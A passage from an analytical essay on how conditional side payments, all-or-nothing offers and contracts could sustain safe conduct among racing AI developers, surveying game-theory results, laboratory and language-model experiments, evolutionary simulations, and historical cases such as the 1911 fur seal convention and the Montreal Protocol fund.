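Going first is less attractive if a developer can offer only conduct payments. It then cannot bind itself, so it will race, and it must pay its rival P − L to get the rival to be safe anyway. That leaves it with T + L − P, which is better than P only if T + L exceeds 2P. In Goranko and Turrini's dilemma, T + L is 5 and 2P is 6, so neither player has a worthwhile first offer. Neither developer has one in Fernández Domingos and Han's race either, at any risk level that produces a prisoner's dilemma.

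A player may prefer to wait even when making the first offer would be profitable. In a larger game that Goranko and Turrini work through, the row player gets about 6 by making the first offer and 9 by waiting, while the column player gets 5 by going first and about 8 by waiting.

Their remedy is an all-or-nothing offer, a pair of conduct payments that bind only if the other side accepts both. A could propose that each pay the other 3.1 for being safe. If B accepts, Safe is dominant and each gets 4. If B refuses, neither owes anything and each gets 3, so A risks nothing by proposing. B also can't keep A's promise of 3.1 while cutting its own to 1.1, because rejecting either payment cancels both.

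B could still refuse and ask for a larger share. In *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers*, Goranko and Turrini (2013) study this bargaining as a game. The players take turns to make, accept or reject offers, and the talks end when both pass. If the talks never end, both players get their worst result. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the value of time and on the rules for leaving the talks.

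If the players lose nothing by delaying, and each keeps to a fixed minimum it will accept, every equilibrium reaches the highest combined payoff. However, that payoff can be divided in any way. In a dilemma where mutual safety is worth 8 to the pair, every possible split of the 8 occurs in some equilibrium. Without fixed minimums, the players can also get stuck on an inefficient deal. In one example, they settle for 3 each although an outcome worth 7 is available, because proposing anything better would lead to talks that end badly for the proposer.

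Suppose either player can opt out, which returns both to the last version of the game they both accepted. Then every equilibrium gives each player at least what it expected from the original game. This protects a weak bargainer, but it does not rule out inefficient deals when delay does not reduce the players' payoffs.

**If delay reduces payoffs**, and the players can neither withdraw offers nor opt out, players with fixed minimums agree at once on the outcome with the highest combined payoff and divide that payoff according to their patience. When each round of delay reduces both players' payoffs by 10 percent, the first proposer gets 4.21 of the 8 and the other player gets 3.79. If the second player loses 20 percent a round instead, the first proposer gets 5.71 and the second player gets 2.29. In the dilemma with P = 3, the second player would then be worse off than with no deal, so the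 right to opt out matters. When players can opt out and the original game has a single, inefficient predicted payoff for each, both get strictly more than that payoff.

Goranko and Turrini leave open the full analysis of costly delay when players can withdraw offers, but they observe that the right to withdraw can partly replace an all-or-nothing offer. A player can make an ordinary offer, wait for a matching one and withdraw its own if none arrives, though each attempt uses up time.

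In a race, delay is likely to hurt both sides, which favors quick agreement in this model. But the model assumes that neither developer builds during the talks. A developer that could keep building while it negotiated might benefit from delay.

### Restricting offers or requiring consent

Another remedy is to rule out the unusual form of offer that spoils cooperation in the contribution game. Varian (1994), in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*, describes two-stage "compensation mechanisms" that have efficient equilibria in many settings, including the prisoner's dilemma. In a simple version, each player first offers to pay the other for cooperating, and then both choose whether to cooperate. Jackson and Wilkie explain that their result differs from Varian's, and from Guttman's earlier one, because Varian and Guttman allow payments only for what the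 other player does.

Suppose both players in the contribution game offer slightly more than 2. Contributing is then A's dominant strategy, and A is not allowed to make the promise that would weaken B's reward. If A cuts its own offer below 2, B stops contributing and A's payoff falls from 2 to about 1. Each player can therefore gain only by trimming its offer towards 2.

The restriction does not prevent the cut from 3.1 to 1.1 in Goranko and Turrini's dilemma, because both offers are ordinary conduct payments. There, a mechanism limited to conduct payments can support mutual safety as an equilibrium but not as a dominant strategy. The developers would also need a way to enforce the limit. Jackson and Wilkie suggest a contract that forbids further contracts between the same parties.

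They also suggest rewriting the payoffs so that neither player would want to make further offers. Splitting the combined payoff from every outcome evenly would achieve this, because both players would then want the same outcome. Even in the dilemma with P = 3, where equal sharing does not make Safe dominant, mutual safety would remain stable if further offers were allowed, but mutual unsafety would not.

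Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016), in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, let players propose contracts that others can accept or refuse. As Goranko and Turrini describe an earlier version of that work, the players first propose contracts, then decide which to sign, and finally choose their actions. A contract can require payments from the player who signs it as well as from the one who proposed it, so it can contain penalties as well as rewards. In that version, some equilibrium attains every efficient outcome that gives each player at least its worst equilibrium payoff in the original game. In the dilemma with P = 3, this covers any division of the 8 that leaves both developers with 3 or more. The published paper finds that with two players, all equilibria that meet its consistency requirement are efficient, whether or not the players can stay out of the negotiations. (The number of players matters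 for both this result and Jackson and Wilkie's.)

These results differ from the negative one mainly because of what happens to B's promise when A changes its own. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, B's promise stays in force, so A can change its own promise and still collect B's payment. With an all-or-nothing offer or a contract that B must sign, A needs B's consent to the new terms. Varian's mechanism leaves B's promise in force but limits what A can do with it.

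The timing of offers seems to matter less than consent to them. Jackson and Wilkie argue that taking turns would not restore efficiency as long as each player can respond to the other's offers. Yamada (2005), in *Alternate contracts for side payments*, finds that alternating offers preserve more efficient equilibria of a certain type than simultaneous offers do. In Yamada's game, however, the second player's offer ends the negotiation, and Goranko and Turrini compare that player to a dictator.

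A signed agreement between two developers is therefore more promising than separate public promises, at least when both know the payoffs. Varian states that assumption in his title, but rival AI companies may not know each other's payoffs. If a company could exaggerate its gains from racing, it would have a reason to, because its rival would then have to offer more.

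## When there are more than two developers

Two developers can support mutual safety only if it gives each of them at least its solo payoff, and in some races it doesn't. A third developer can make the promises harder to undo, but it can also profit from an agreement without signing it.

Take three developers that share the danger of a disaster. Being safe costs a developer 3 and is worth 4 to each of the others:

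| Number of safe developers | Payoff if safe | Payoff if unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | – |

Being unsafe is the dominant strategy because it saves a developer 3 whatever the others do. All three developers therefore choose it and get 0, although each would get 5 if all were safe.

### Promises that one rival cannot cancel

Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, every equilibrium of the original game can still occur when players can promise payments. They also prove that an outcome in which each player settles on one action is supportable if every player likes it at least as much as some original equilibrium. Mutual safety in the example is supportable because it gives everyone 5 instead of 0. Likewise, three firms that compete on quantity can support a cartel, but two such firms cannot.

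Releasing a rival from its promise costs more when there are more than two developers. Suppose A promises to pay B 24 if A is unsafe. If there are only two developers, B can promise to pay A 24 in the same case, and the payments cancel at no cost to B. With three developers, A can promise 24 each to B and C. To make Unsafe attractive to A again, B must then pay A at least 45, which is the 48 A owes less the 3 it saves by being unsafe. B receives only 24 from A, so it loses at least 21 on the payments. No change in the developers' choices could be worth more than 11 to B, so B would lose overall by releasing A.

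Unconditional promises to be safe would still allow free-riding. If A and B made them, C could promise nothing, be unsafe and get 8. In the proof, each developer instead commits to matching the others. It owes the large sum if it is unsafe while all the others are safe, or if it is safe while any other is unsafe. If C then makes no promise, A and B go back to being unsafe and C gets 0.

Conditional payments can also sustain a bad outcome. In an assurance game, mutual unsafety does not survive with two developers, but it does with three, because each developer can use the payments to commit to being unsafe and no single rival can afford to release it from that commitment.

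The third player can be an outside party rather than a developer. Jackson and Wilkie add an inactive player to a two-player game. This player makes no choices and cares only about the payments it receives. Its presence makes mutual contribution supportable in their contribution game, which is not possible with two players alone. Each active player promises money to the inactive player as well as to its rival, so the rival can no longer cancel the promise by returning its own share. Jackson and Wilkie compare this to a deposit in escrow, which the holder returns or keeps depending on what the players do.

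The holder must also refuse side deals. Jackson and Wilkie caution that their results assume only one player changes its plans at a time. If B and C act together, they can each return the 24 that A promised them and release A at no cost. With two developers and a deposit holder, one developer and the holder could do the same. In many games, groups that can act together would demand more in total than the game can pay out, which is how cooperation fails between two players. A holder that keeps forfeited deposits gains when a developer breaks its promise, so it would need a stronger reason to stay honest.

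### Promises the developers can afford

In the example, each developer promises 48 in total, although none can earn more than 8. The proof uses a sum large enough for any game, and a smaller one may work in a particular case. Jackson and Wilkie also assume that nobody can refuse a payment.

*Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments* (Yamada, 2003) lets players refuse payments. It also considers a budget limit, under which no player can promise more than it earns in the outcome that triggers the payment. The right to refuse does not by itself help sustain mutual contribution. In the two-player contribution game, A can refuse everything B offers and promise B 1.5 if B contributes alone. B then contributes, and A ends with 2.5, more than the 2 it would get from mutual contribution.

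Contracts that depend on one another can support cooperation. In Yamada's arrangement, no payment takes effect unless every player accepts all the payments offered to it, and each player accepts only if everyone has announced the agreed terms. With any number of players, this supports the outcome with the highest combined payoff, provided each player gets at least what it would in some equilibrium of the original game. The promised payments stay within the budget limit if no player's agreed payoff is negative.

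The payments are also much smaller. A player that breaks the agreement alone pays its gain to the others in equal shares. In the example, A would gain 3 by being the only unsafe developer, so it would pay B and C 1.5 each and end up with 5, the same as if it had been safe. A slightly larger payment would make safety the better choice for A.

### The gain from staying out

If A refuses to sign, Yamada's agreement lapses and all three developers go back to being unsafe. But B and C would then have a reason to make a new agreement without A, because they would get 1 each instead of 0 if both were safe. A would then get 8, more than the 5 it would have had as a member.

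Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, model this choice in two stages. Each player decides whether to take part, and then only those who take part bargain. Applied to the three developers, their model gives these payoffs:

| Who joins | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 5 | – |
| Two | 1 | 8 |
| One or none | 0 | 0 |

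Full membership is not an equilibrium, because any member would gain 3 by leaving. In one equilibrium exactly two developers join, with a combined payoff of 10 instead of 15, and in another nobody joins. If the developers have no way to settle who stays out, each may join with probability 0.4. All three are then safe only 6 percent of the time, and 65 percent of the time there is no agreement.

Dixit and Olson find outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient in their model, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. Ellingsen and Paltseva reach a stronger conclusion for contracts among more than two players who may stay out of the negotiations. In some situations, every equilibrium that meets their consistency requirement is inefficient. This typically happens with shared goods, because some players stay out to benefit from the others' agreement.

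More developers can make this much worse. If they can form only one agreement, it is stable at the size of the smallest group whose members gain by being safe even if no one else is. In the example, that size is two, however many developers there are. With ten developers, the two members would get 1 each and the eight outsiders 8 each, although all ten would get 33 each if everyone were safe. If one developer's safety were instead worth only 0.5 to each of the others, the smallest such group would be eight, so a less valuable agreement can attract more members.

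Free-riding is a greater danger when developers mainly want to reduce a shared hazard than when they compete for a prize. Suppose developers A, B and C compete for a prize of 100 and have no other costs or income. An unsafe developer beats any safe one, but each unsafe developer has a 30 percent chance of losing its winnings. If A stays out of the agreement and races, B and C get nothing by being safe, so they race too and A expects 23.3. If A joins, all three are safe and A expects 33.3, so A has a reason to join. But a developer that refuses for a reason other than free-riding can still destroy the agreement, because the others would then race too.

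### Later talks and private contracts

B and C could also return to A after signing their own agreement. A's safety is worth 8 to them together and costs A only 3. If A and the pair split the gain of 5 equally, they pay A 5.5. All three are then safe, but A ends with 10.5 and the others with 2.25 each. A has even more reason to hold out if it expects later talks, and it can race in the meantime.

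*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) illustrates the loss from waiting with two families on an island who want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poorer one costs 25 and is worth 20. If they buy the good cable together, each gains 8. If one family refuses to take part, the other buys the poorer cable and later sells access to it. The family that refused then gains 10 and the buyer only 5. Together they gain 15 instead of 16, because the buyer gets only half of what the cable is worth to its neighbor and so chooses the poorer one.

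Ellingsen and Paltseva extend this to larger groups that can sell access to what they build, as developers might with a jointly funded safety tool. When fixed costs are negligible, their formulas imply that not every player will join a group of three if an outsider can later keep more than about 63 percent of what access is worth to it. With ten players, the threshold is about 53 percent. These results depend on the assumption that a player can ignore all offers for as long as it likes but cannot make an early offer of its own. They concede that the second part of this assumption is debatable.

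Outsiders' payoffs also matter in *Contracting with Externalities and Outside Options* (2004), which models players who form groups over time. Very patient players have an efficient equilibrium if a player's payoff from leaving does not depend on what the others do, but every equilibrium of the type studied may be inefficient if it does. A developer's payoff from leaving a safety agreement does depend on the others, since it still benefits from the members' restraint.

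Developers may be unable to negotiate as one group. In *Contractual Chains* (Watson 2024), players can contract only in pairs, and nobody else sees the terms. One example has two technology firms, each with its own supplier, and the best outcome is worth a total of 16 to the four of them. Suppose they all propose contracts and then all accept or refuse at the same time. A supplier can refuse and act selfishly while the other supplier, unaware, keeps to the plan. Each supplier can secure 9 this way, and each firm can secure 2 by signing nothing. These amounts add up to 22, which is more than 16, so the best outcome cannot be an equilibrium.

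Watson shows that a different procedure has an efficient equilibrium whenever a chain of possible contracts connects all the players. They agree on contracts in sequence and can later cancel them for a penalty. They also guarantee one another's conduct, so B might owe C money if A is unsafe. A developer that disrupts the arrangement sets off a series of cancellations that usually ends in the original equilibrium. A company that could contract with two laboratories might therefore link them even if they could not contract with each other directly. However, the procedure can take many rounds and requires everyone's actions to be verifiable to everyone.

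### Keeping everyone in

The efficient equilibria in these models depend on a threat that if one developer refuses, the others will not go ahead without it. An agreement that takes effect only if everyone signs is a natural way to make that threat. *Smart Contracting in Network Markets* studies a protocol of this kind for bargaining between pairs of firms. All the contracts become binding together once every firm has approved the terms proposed to it. In the equilibria the paper considers, the firms immediately agree on efficient terms.

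In the race, B and C would also have to rule out a second agreement between themselves. Jackson and Wilkie's matching promises do this by binding B and C to race if A does. B and C cannot cancel those promises on their own, because each would owe money to A as well as to the other. But A gains when they are safe, so it has a reason to waive its share. If B and C also release each other, A gets 8 and they get 1 each, so all three do better than in a race. A court or government might also refuse to enforce a promise to develop dangerously.

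Ellingsen and Paltseva propose changing who owns the assets needed to act. Free-riding depends on each player's right to take any action it likes, and collective ownership of an asset can remove the right to take actions that require it. Developers that shared ownership of their data centers, for example, could deny computing power to a member that wanted to race. They would have to pool the centers before any of them decided to stay out.

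An outsider might pay developers not to cooperate. In *The Freedom to Contract and the Free-Rider Problem*, Neeman argues that a single party can manipulate a large group by offering its members contracts that encourage free-riding, and that this danger can justify restricting such contracts. For example, a supplier that profits from a faster race could offer each developer a discount for staying out of a safety agreement.

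### Who pays, and how much

Several rivals can each pay part of a developer's reward for being safe. In the shared-danger example, a developer needs slightly more than 3 in total, or just over 1.5 from each of the other two. With ten developers, it would need about 0.33 from each of the other nine. The total per developer stays the same because the saving from being unsafe doesn't change.

In a contest for a prize, the total grows. The same race for 100 gives these figures:

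| Developers | Each one's share if all are safe | Gain from being the only unsafe one | Payment each must exceed for Safe to be dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 60 | 60 |

With more developers, each has a smaller share to lose by racing, while a lone unsafe developer still expects to win 70. In a race of ten, each developer must be able to collect a payment for being safe worth six times its share of the prize. These payments cancel out if everyone is safe. If one developer races alone, it owes the other nine a total of 60, and it may have nothing to pay with after a setback.

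Payments don't cancel out when only some developers need them. Suppose A and B would be safe anyway and C would not. Being safe would cost C 3 units and be worth 4 to each of the others, so A or B could pay for it alone and still gain. But each would rather let the other pay. The total cost also rises with each additional developer that has to be paid.

### Entry and extortion

Paying people not to cause harm can encourage others to put themselves in a position to cause it. Medema (2014), in *The World(s) in the Model(s)*, traces this objection to Coase's argument to the 1960s. Stanislaw Wellisz suggested in 1964 that people could extract payments by threatening to start harmful businesses. Two years later, David Bramhall and Edwin Mills argued that paying polluters to pollute less raises their profits and attracts new firms, whereas charging them for pollution drives firms out.

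The legal scholar Guido Calabresi raised the problem of entry as an objection in 1965 but withdrew it in 1968, reasoning that the bargaining that solves the original problem can also deal with new entrants. Herbert Mohring and J. Hayden Boyd revived the objection in 1971. They pointed out that the holder of a right to payment collects only by carrying on a particular activity, so the right is not an unconditional grant.

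Mutual payments give newcomers little to gain, since a new member owes as much as it receives when everyone is safe. One-sided payments are easier to exploit. If a company can spend 1 on a credible plan to race and then collect 3 for dropping it, it makes a profit of 2 without building anything. An existing developer that would have been safe anyway has a similar reason to start racing so that it can be paid to stop. Verifying that it stopped would not show whether it ever meant to continue.

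The developers could limit payments to companies that could already race on some past date. That would remove the reward for new threats, but it would also leave later entrants with no payment for being safe. Calabresi's answer would require a bargain with every company that might enter, and each could hold out as A does.

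## Experiments with people and simulated developers

The calculations so far assume that developers work out their payoffs and act on them. When economists tested this assumption by letting people pay each other to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rose sharply. But in a race between imaginary AI companies, people responded much less to the size of the risk than the theory predicts.

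### Paying a partner to cooperate

Laboratory tests of Coase's argument go back to the early 1980s. In those experiments, one member of a pair controlled a choice that affected both, and the two could agree on a payment. Charness and colleagues report that such pairs generally bargained well. A race is harder because each side needs a reason to hold back.

*Pre-play contracting in the prisoner's dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999) was the first test of Varian's mechanism on a two-sided problem of this kind. One player had R = 6, T = 9, L = 0 and P = 3, and the other had R = 7, T = 11, L = 0 and P = 4. If the first player is promised 4 for cooperating and the second is promised 5, each earns one unit more by cooperating whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Players cooperated 26 percent of the time when they could not make promises and 50.5 percent when they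 could. Some of the remaining defections presumably followed promises that were too small.

Charness and colleagues chose games in which moderate payments leave two equilibria. They ran nine sessions of 16 people each at the University of California, Santa Barbara, with two payment sessions and one control session for each of three games. In each of 25 periods, participants were paired at random, announced a binding payment in whole cents for their partner's cooperation, saw their partner's promise and then chose whether to cooperate. The table gives the two thresholds for the payment promised to each player, T − R and P − L, in cents.

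| Game | Player 1's thresholds | Player 2's thresholds | Cooperation without payments | Cooperation with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 and 20 | 8 and 16 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| 2 | 8 and 16 | 8 and 16 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| 3 | 8 and 24 | 8 and 28 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

The increase was statistically significant in every game. About 68 percent of the pairs of promises were large enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

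People cooperated least when the promises were too small for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. Cooperation was 10 to 25 percentage points higher when a promise only just reached the lower threshold, at which a player who expects the other to cooperate is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. It was another 18 to 38 points higher when both promises exceeded that threshold.

Once mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, players were 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to cooperate for each extra cent they were offered. The amount they had promised to pay made no measurable difference to whether they cooperated, as Goranko's analysis implies.

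A player who is unsure whether the partner will cooperate has good reason to want a promised payment above the minimum. In Game 2, a player promised 9 cents should cooperate only if the partner is more than 87.5 percent likely to cooperate. With a promise of 14 cents, that threshold falls to 25 percent. Yet both players cooperated on 23 of the 27 occasions when both had promised exactly 9 cents.

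Equal promises seem to have helped for a reason that isn't in the payoff table. These are the rates of mutual cooperation when both promises were above the lower threshold and within the range that the theory supports:

| Effect of the promises on payoffs from mutual cooperation | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal promises, payoffs unchanged | 94% | 73% | 40% |
| Payoffs closer together | 65% | 71% | 40% |
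| Payoffs further apart | 60% | 55% | 25% |

The 94 percent comes from only 17 pairs, but equal promises also helped in a regression across all three games. Charness and colleagues suggest that players may have read equal promises as a sign that both recognized the problem. A general preference for equality does not explain the pattern well, since a narrower gap in payoffs made a player significantly more likely to cooperate only when the gap favored that player.

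Payments can be useful without making cooperation dominant. Cooperation was about as common in these games as in Andreoni and Varian's, even though moderate promises left mutual defection as a second equilibrium. The promises could also be smaller relative to the joint payoff from mutual defection. In Andreoni and Varian's game, that payoff was 7, and the two promises had to total 9 to make cooperation strictly better. In the later games, promises just above the lower thresholds totaled only 30 to 42 percent of the joint payoff. Charness and colleagues are wary of comparing the two experiments because the participants came from different populations.

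Game 3 may be the best guide to an AI race. Mutual cooperation raises the players' combined payoff by 33 percent in Game 3, 77 percent in Game 1 and 91 percent in Game 2. The Game 3 figure is the closest to the 24 percent gain from mutual safety in Fernández Domingos and Han's race with a 30 percent risk. Game 3 also leaves more room for distrust. Mutual defection can be part of an equilibrium of the whole game, including the offer stage, unless at least one promise exceeds 16 cents, and more than three quarters of the promises in the relevant range were for 16 cents or less.

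The researchers recruited mostly graduate students and undergraduates with high grades because they wanted people likely to find the right payments. Participants earned about $15 for an hour, knew every payoff and could rely on promises being kept. Companies would have much more at stake and much less information. They would also face the same rivals repeatedly, whereas participants never knew whether they had met a partner before.

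### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others had ordinary reasons for not finishing, such as running out of time or losing their partner. Each participant ran a company in the race described earlier and could see both companies' previous moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The maximum risk of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

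The researchers registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. The average frequency of unsafe choices was almost identical at the two risk levels, differing by about 0.03 standard deviations.

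This result is striking because the researchers' own evolutionary model predicts a steep drop in unsafe play between those two levels. *Humans Are More Diverse*, a later paper on the same race, reports that at the model's main reference setting, unsafe play is 98 percent when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 1.9 percent when it is 90 percent.

The researchers added the 10 percent treatment later, to look for a clearer contrast, after noticing that many people began with an unsafe move and then responded to their rival. Behavior in that treatment differed from behavior at both higher risk levels by about a third of a standard deviation. One caption in the paper describes unsafe play as more common at the higher risks, but the regression estimates and the discussion of the model suggest that it was less common, as one would expect.

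The other findings come from exploratory regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is that participants tended to choose Unsafe after their rival did. In the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. In the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, the association was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

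The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both companies had just chosen Safe, a company that was further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was significant in one version of the full regression (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). When a company had just chosen Unsafe and its rival had chosen Safe, the estimates show the opposite effect, with a company that was further behind less likely to choose Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe on their first move were somewhat more likely to choose it later.

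These results are associations, since each move depends on everything that happened before it. The regressions also explain only a small part of the variation between choices. The experiment had no treatment without a rival, so it can't show how much unsafe play the competition caused.

### What this means for the size of a payment

If each developer makes one choice for the whole race, the payment needed to make safety the dominant strategy is 21.8 units at a risk of 60 percent but only 1.4 units at 90 percent. People behaved almost identically at those two risk levels, so payments calculated this way would offer one group about fifteen times as much as the other to change the same behavior.

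Some of the unsafe play at 90 percent may have been a sensible response to the financial incentives, since a single unsafe round can win the whole prize at little risk. A payment of 1.4 would be far too small even for players who cared only about their earnings.

Even so, people do not seem to have followed the payoffs closely. Fernández Domingos and Han's model fit the data best when its simulated players responded only weakly to differences in earnings. When such a player compares itself with one that earned 50 units more, it has a 62 percent chance of copying the other's strategy, whereas in the reference version of the model it would almost always do so. The noise in the fitted model may partly reflect confusion or mistakes, so the figure does not measure how much people care about money. But it is a reason to expect some unsafe play even when a payment exceeds the calculated threshold.

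Responses to a rival could make a payment more effective than its size suggests. If one company's unsafe behavior provokes the other to be unsafe too, paying one to be safe also removes a reason for the other to be unsafe. The same pattern could make a payment fragile if a company loses the whole sum after being unsafe even once. Many participants made an unsafe opening move, and after such a move the promised payment would give a company no further reason to be safe.

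Paying separately for each safe round would preserve the incentive to stay safe after a lapse, but companies would have to promise very large payments. In a nine-round race with a 90 percent risk, one unsafe round against a safe rival is worth 40.4 units, so the payment for each safe round would have to be more than 40.4 units. Each company would then have to promise more than three and a half times the prize in total, although the debts would cancel if both stayed safe.

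### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models into the race in place of people. They tested seven models, mostly small and fast ones, and recorded the moves of 60 players for each. These races had no payments. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

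Similar averages can come from different behavior. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of unsafe choices for people and for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the companies, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. People also varied much more than copies of the same model. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening sequences into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people, but only two among Claude Opus 5 players. A payment that led one model to choose safely might therefore have little effect on another model, or on people.

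A valid move is poor evidence that a model understands the race. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven, answered 685 test questions about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and read one-round payoffs without error, but it got only 22 percent of the questions about updating the state of the race right, and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. A player that can't calculate an expected payoff can't tell whether a promised payment is large enough. This result doesn't show that the seven larger models would fail in the same way.

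The wording of the instructions also changed behavior. In races with three to five companies, Pham and colleagues sometimes added a sentence about how the executive the model was playing felt about risk. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it chose Unsafe 6 percent of the time with the most cautious descriptions and 63 percent of the time with the most adventurous ones. Without any description, it chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it led (20 percent), but with the adventurous descriptions it did so more often when it led.

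Anyone who used language models to test payments would have to vary the wording as carefully as the amounts. Otherwise they could easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the money.

### Simulated rewards and sanctions

Evolutionary simulations can show which kinds of conduct spread when incentives are added to a race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues, starts from the race for supremacy described earlier. In that race, over a range of risk levels, imitation leads developers to be unsafe even though they would earn more if all were safe. The incentives change developers' speed instead of paying or fining them. A safe developer can slow down a rival that has just been unsafe, for example by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, or speed up one that has just been safe by sharing knowledge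 or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

Sanctions can work throughout the conflict range if they are severe enough. If a sanction stops both the unsafe developer and the one imposing it, neither can finish. The unsafe developer then loses the prize it would have won, and safe development spreads wherever developers gain more when both are safe than when both are unsafe.

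Weaker incentives have mixed effects. In one simulation with a 75 percent risk of disaster, unsafe developers averaged 34 percent of the population when developers could impose sanctions, but 90 percent when they could only give rewards. But Han and colleagues find that in several scenarios rewards keep development safe and speed it up.

The model's payoffs suggest why rewards are fragile. Two developers that reward each other gain nothing if giving a reward slows each one as much as receiving a reward speeds it up. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and the risk is 75 percent, mutual rewards must raise a safe developer's speed by a net 12.5 percent before they can spread against unsafe development. Even then, a safe developer can accept a reward without giving one, move ahead and take the prize. A pair of conduct payments made together or not at all would prevent this.

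Unlike payments between developers, however, rewards in this model can increase the combined payoff, because shared knowledge can make both developers faster.

Sanctions can also lower welfare, which the model measures by the developers' own payoffs. In a low-risk race, sanctions that slightly reduce the sender's payoff but greatly reduce the target's suppress profitable risk-taking. Rewards don't have that drawback. If a disaster would also hurt the public, though, some of what the researchers call over-regulation might be justified.

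### Voluntary commitments

To use sanctions only where they help, a regulator would have to know how risky the technology is. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) avoid the regulator's need for this knowledge by letting developers choose whether to expose themselves to sanctions. Before the race, two developers may agree to be safe in every round, and neither is bound unless both accept. If a developer signs and then takes risks, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, while a developer that never signed can take risks without penalty.

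This arrangement resembles the all-or-nothing offers of the bargaining models, but with a loss of speed instead of a payment. Han and colleagues find that it produces more safety in the conflict range than sanctions alone, and that it avoids the loss of welfare when the risk is low, because developers in a low-risk race don't commit. For the same reason, it can't protect outsiders from a danger that the developers are willing to accept.

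The promise needs enforcement, because some simulated developers sign to exploit partners that will be safe only under an agreement. If the partners have to enforce it themselves, a developer can also free-ride by signing, behaving safely and letting others bear the cost of punishing violators. An outside institution removes that temptation, but someone still has to pay for it.

The developers in these simulations imitate success and don't negotiate or plan ahead. The results therefore show which strategies could survive but can't show whether a particular company would sign. Most of the analysis also concerns races between two developers. In the underlying model, the range of risks in which safety spreads without incentives disappears as the number of developers grows.

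### Testing payments in a race

None of these studies combines conditional payments with an AI race among people. The payment studies by Andreoni and Varian and by Charness and colleagues did not involve a race. Fernández Domingos and Han studied a race without payments and leave commitments and other remedies to future experiments.

The experiment's race would be a good starting point, but none of its three risk levels produces a prisoner's dilemma when players make one choice for the whole race. A risk of 30 percent would test that central case.

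The experimenters should set the payments for some pairs and let others choose their own. Imposed payments would show whether people act more safely when payments are in place, and chosen payments would show whether people are willing to offer them. Comparing separate promises with all-or-nothing offers would show whether players reduce the amount they owe, as the theory predicts. The imposed payments should include values below, between and above the thresholds for the multi-round race that participants play.

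Each participant would also need a separate deposit, so that a winner could still pay after a setback. In some races, one company's accident should destroy both companies' earnings, because the risk to others is much of what makes an AI race worth stopping.

An experiment would need roughly 140 independent participants in each treatment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of payments as large as that of raising the risk from 10 percent to 60 percent. Because partners influence each other, the number needed in practice would be higher. Payments had a much larger effect in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but those players had no lead to defend and no prize for finishing first.

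## Real payments between rivals, and how competition law treats them

For more than a century, countries and companies have paid others to limit their activities. Some of these payments saved a shared resource. Others kept prices high at customers' expense, so competition authorities would closely examine a similar deal between AI developers.

### Seals and the ozone layer

By 1911 hunters had killed most of the northern fur seals in the North Pacific. The seals bred on a few islands belonging to the United States, Russia and Japan, but crews from Canada and Japan shot them at sea. Hunting at sea was wasteful, because many dead seals sank and pups starved on shore after their mothers died. On land, hunters could pick out young males that the herd could spare.

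In the North Pacific Fur Seal Convention of 1911, the United States, Russia, Japan and Great Britain (acting for Canada) banned their citizens from hunting seals at sea. In return, the United States and Russia each gave Canada and Japan 15 percent of the skins taken on their islands. Japan gave each of the other three 10 percent of its own, smaller harvest. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance.

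Monitoring was fairly easy because sealing ships are hard to hide. Patrols could seize a ship from any member country. The members closed their ports to sealing crews, and they also refused to import skins without an official mark, so hunters from other countries had few places to sell. The herd on the main American islands grew from under 250,000 animals to well over a million before Japan withdrew in 1941.

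Canada and Japan received a share of the harvest instead of a fixed fee, so their payment grew as the herd recovered. The main gain from slowing an AI race would be avoiding a disaster, which brings in no revenue to share. A country that broke the seal treaty also could not gain permanent control of the whole herd, whereas a developer that breaks a safety agreement might gain a permanent lead.

The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is a larger case. China and India were reluctant to give up cheap refrigerants and other chemicals that richer countries had used for decades. In 1990 the richer members agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs of replacing them. The fund began with up to $240 million for three years and has since received more than $4 billion.

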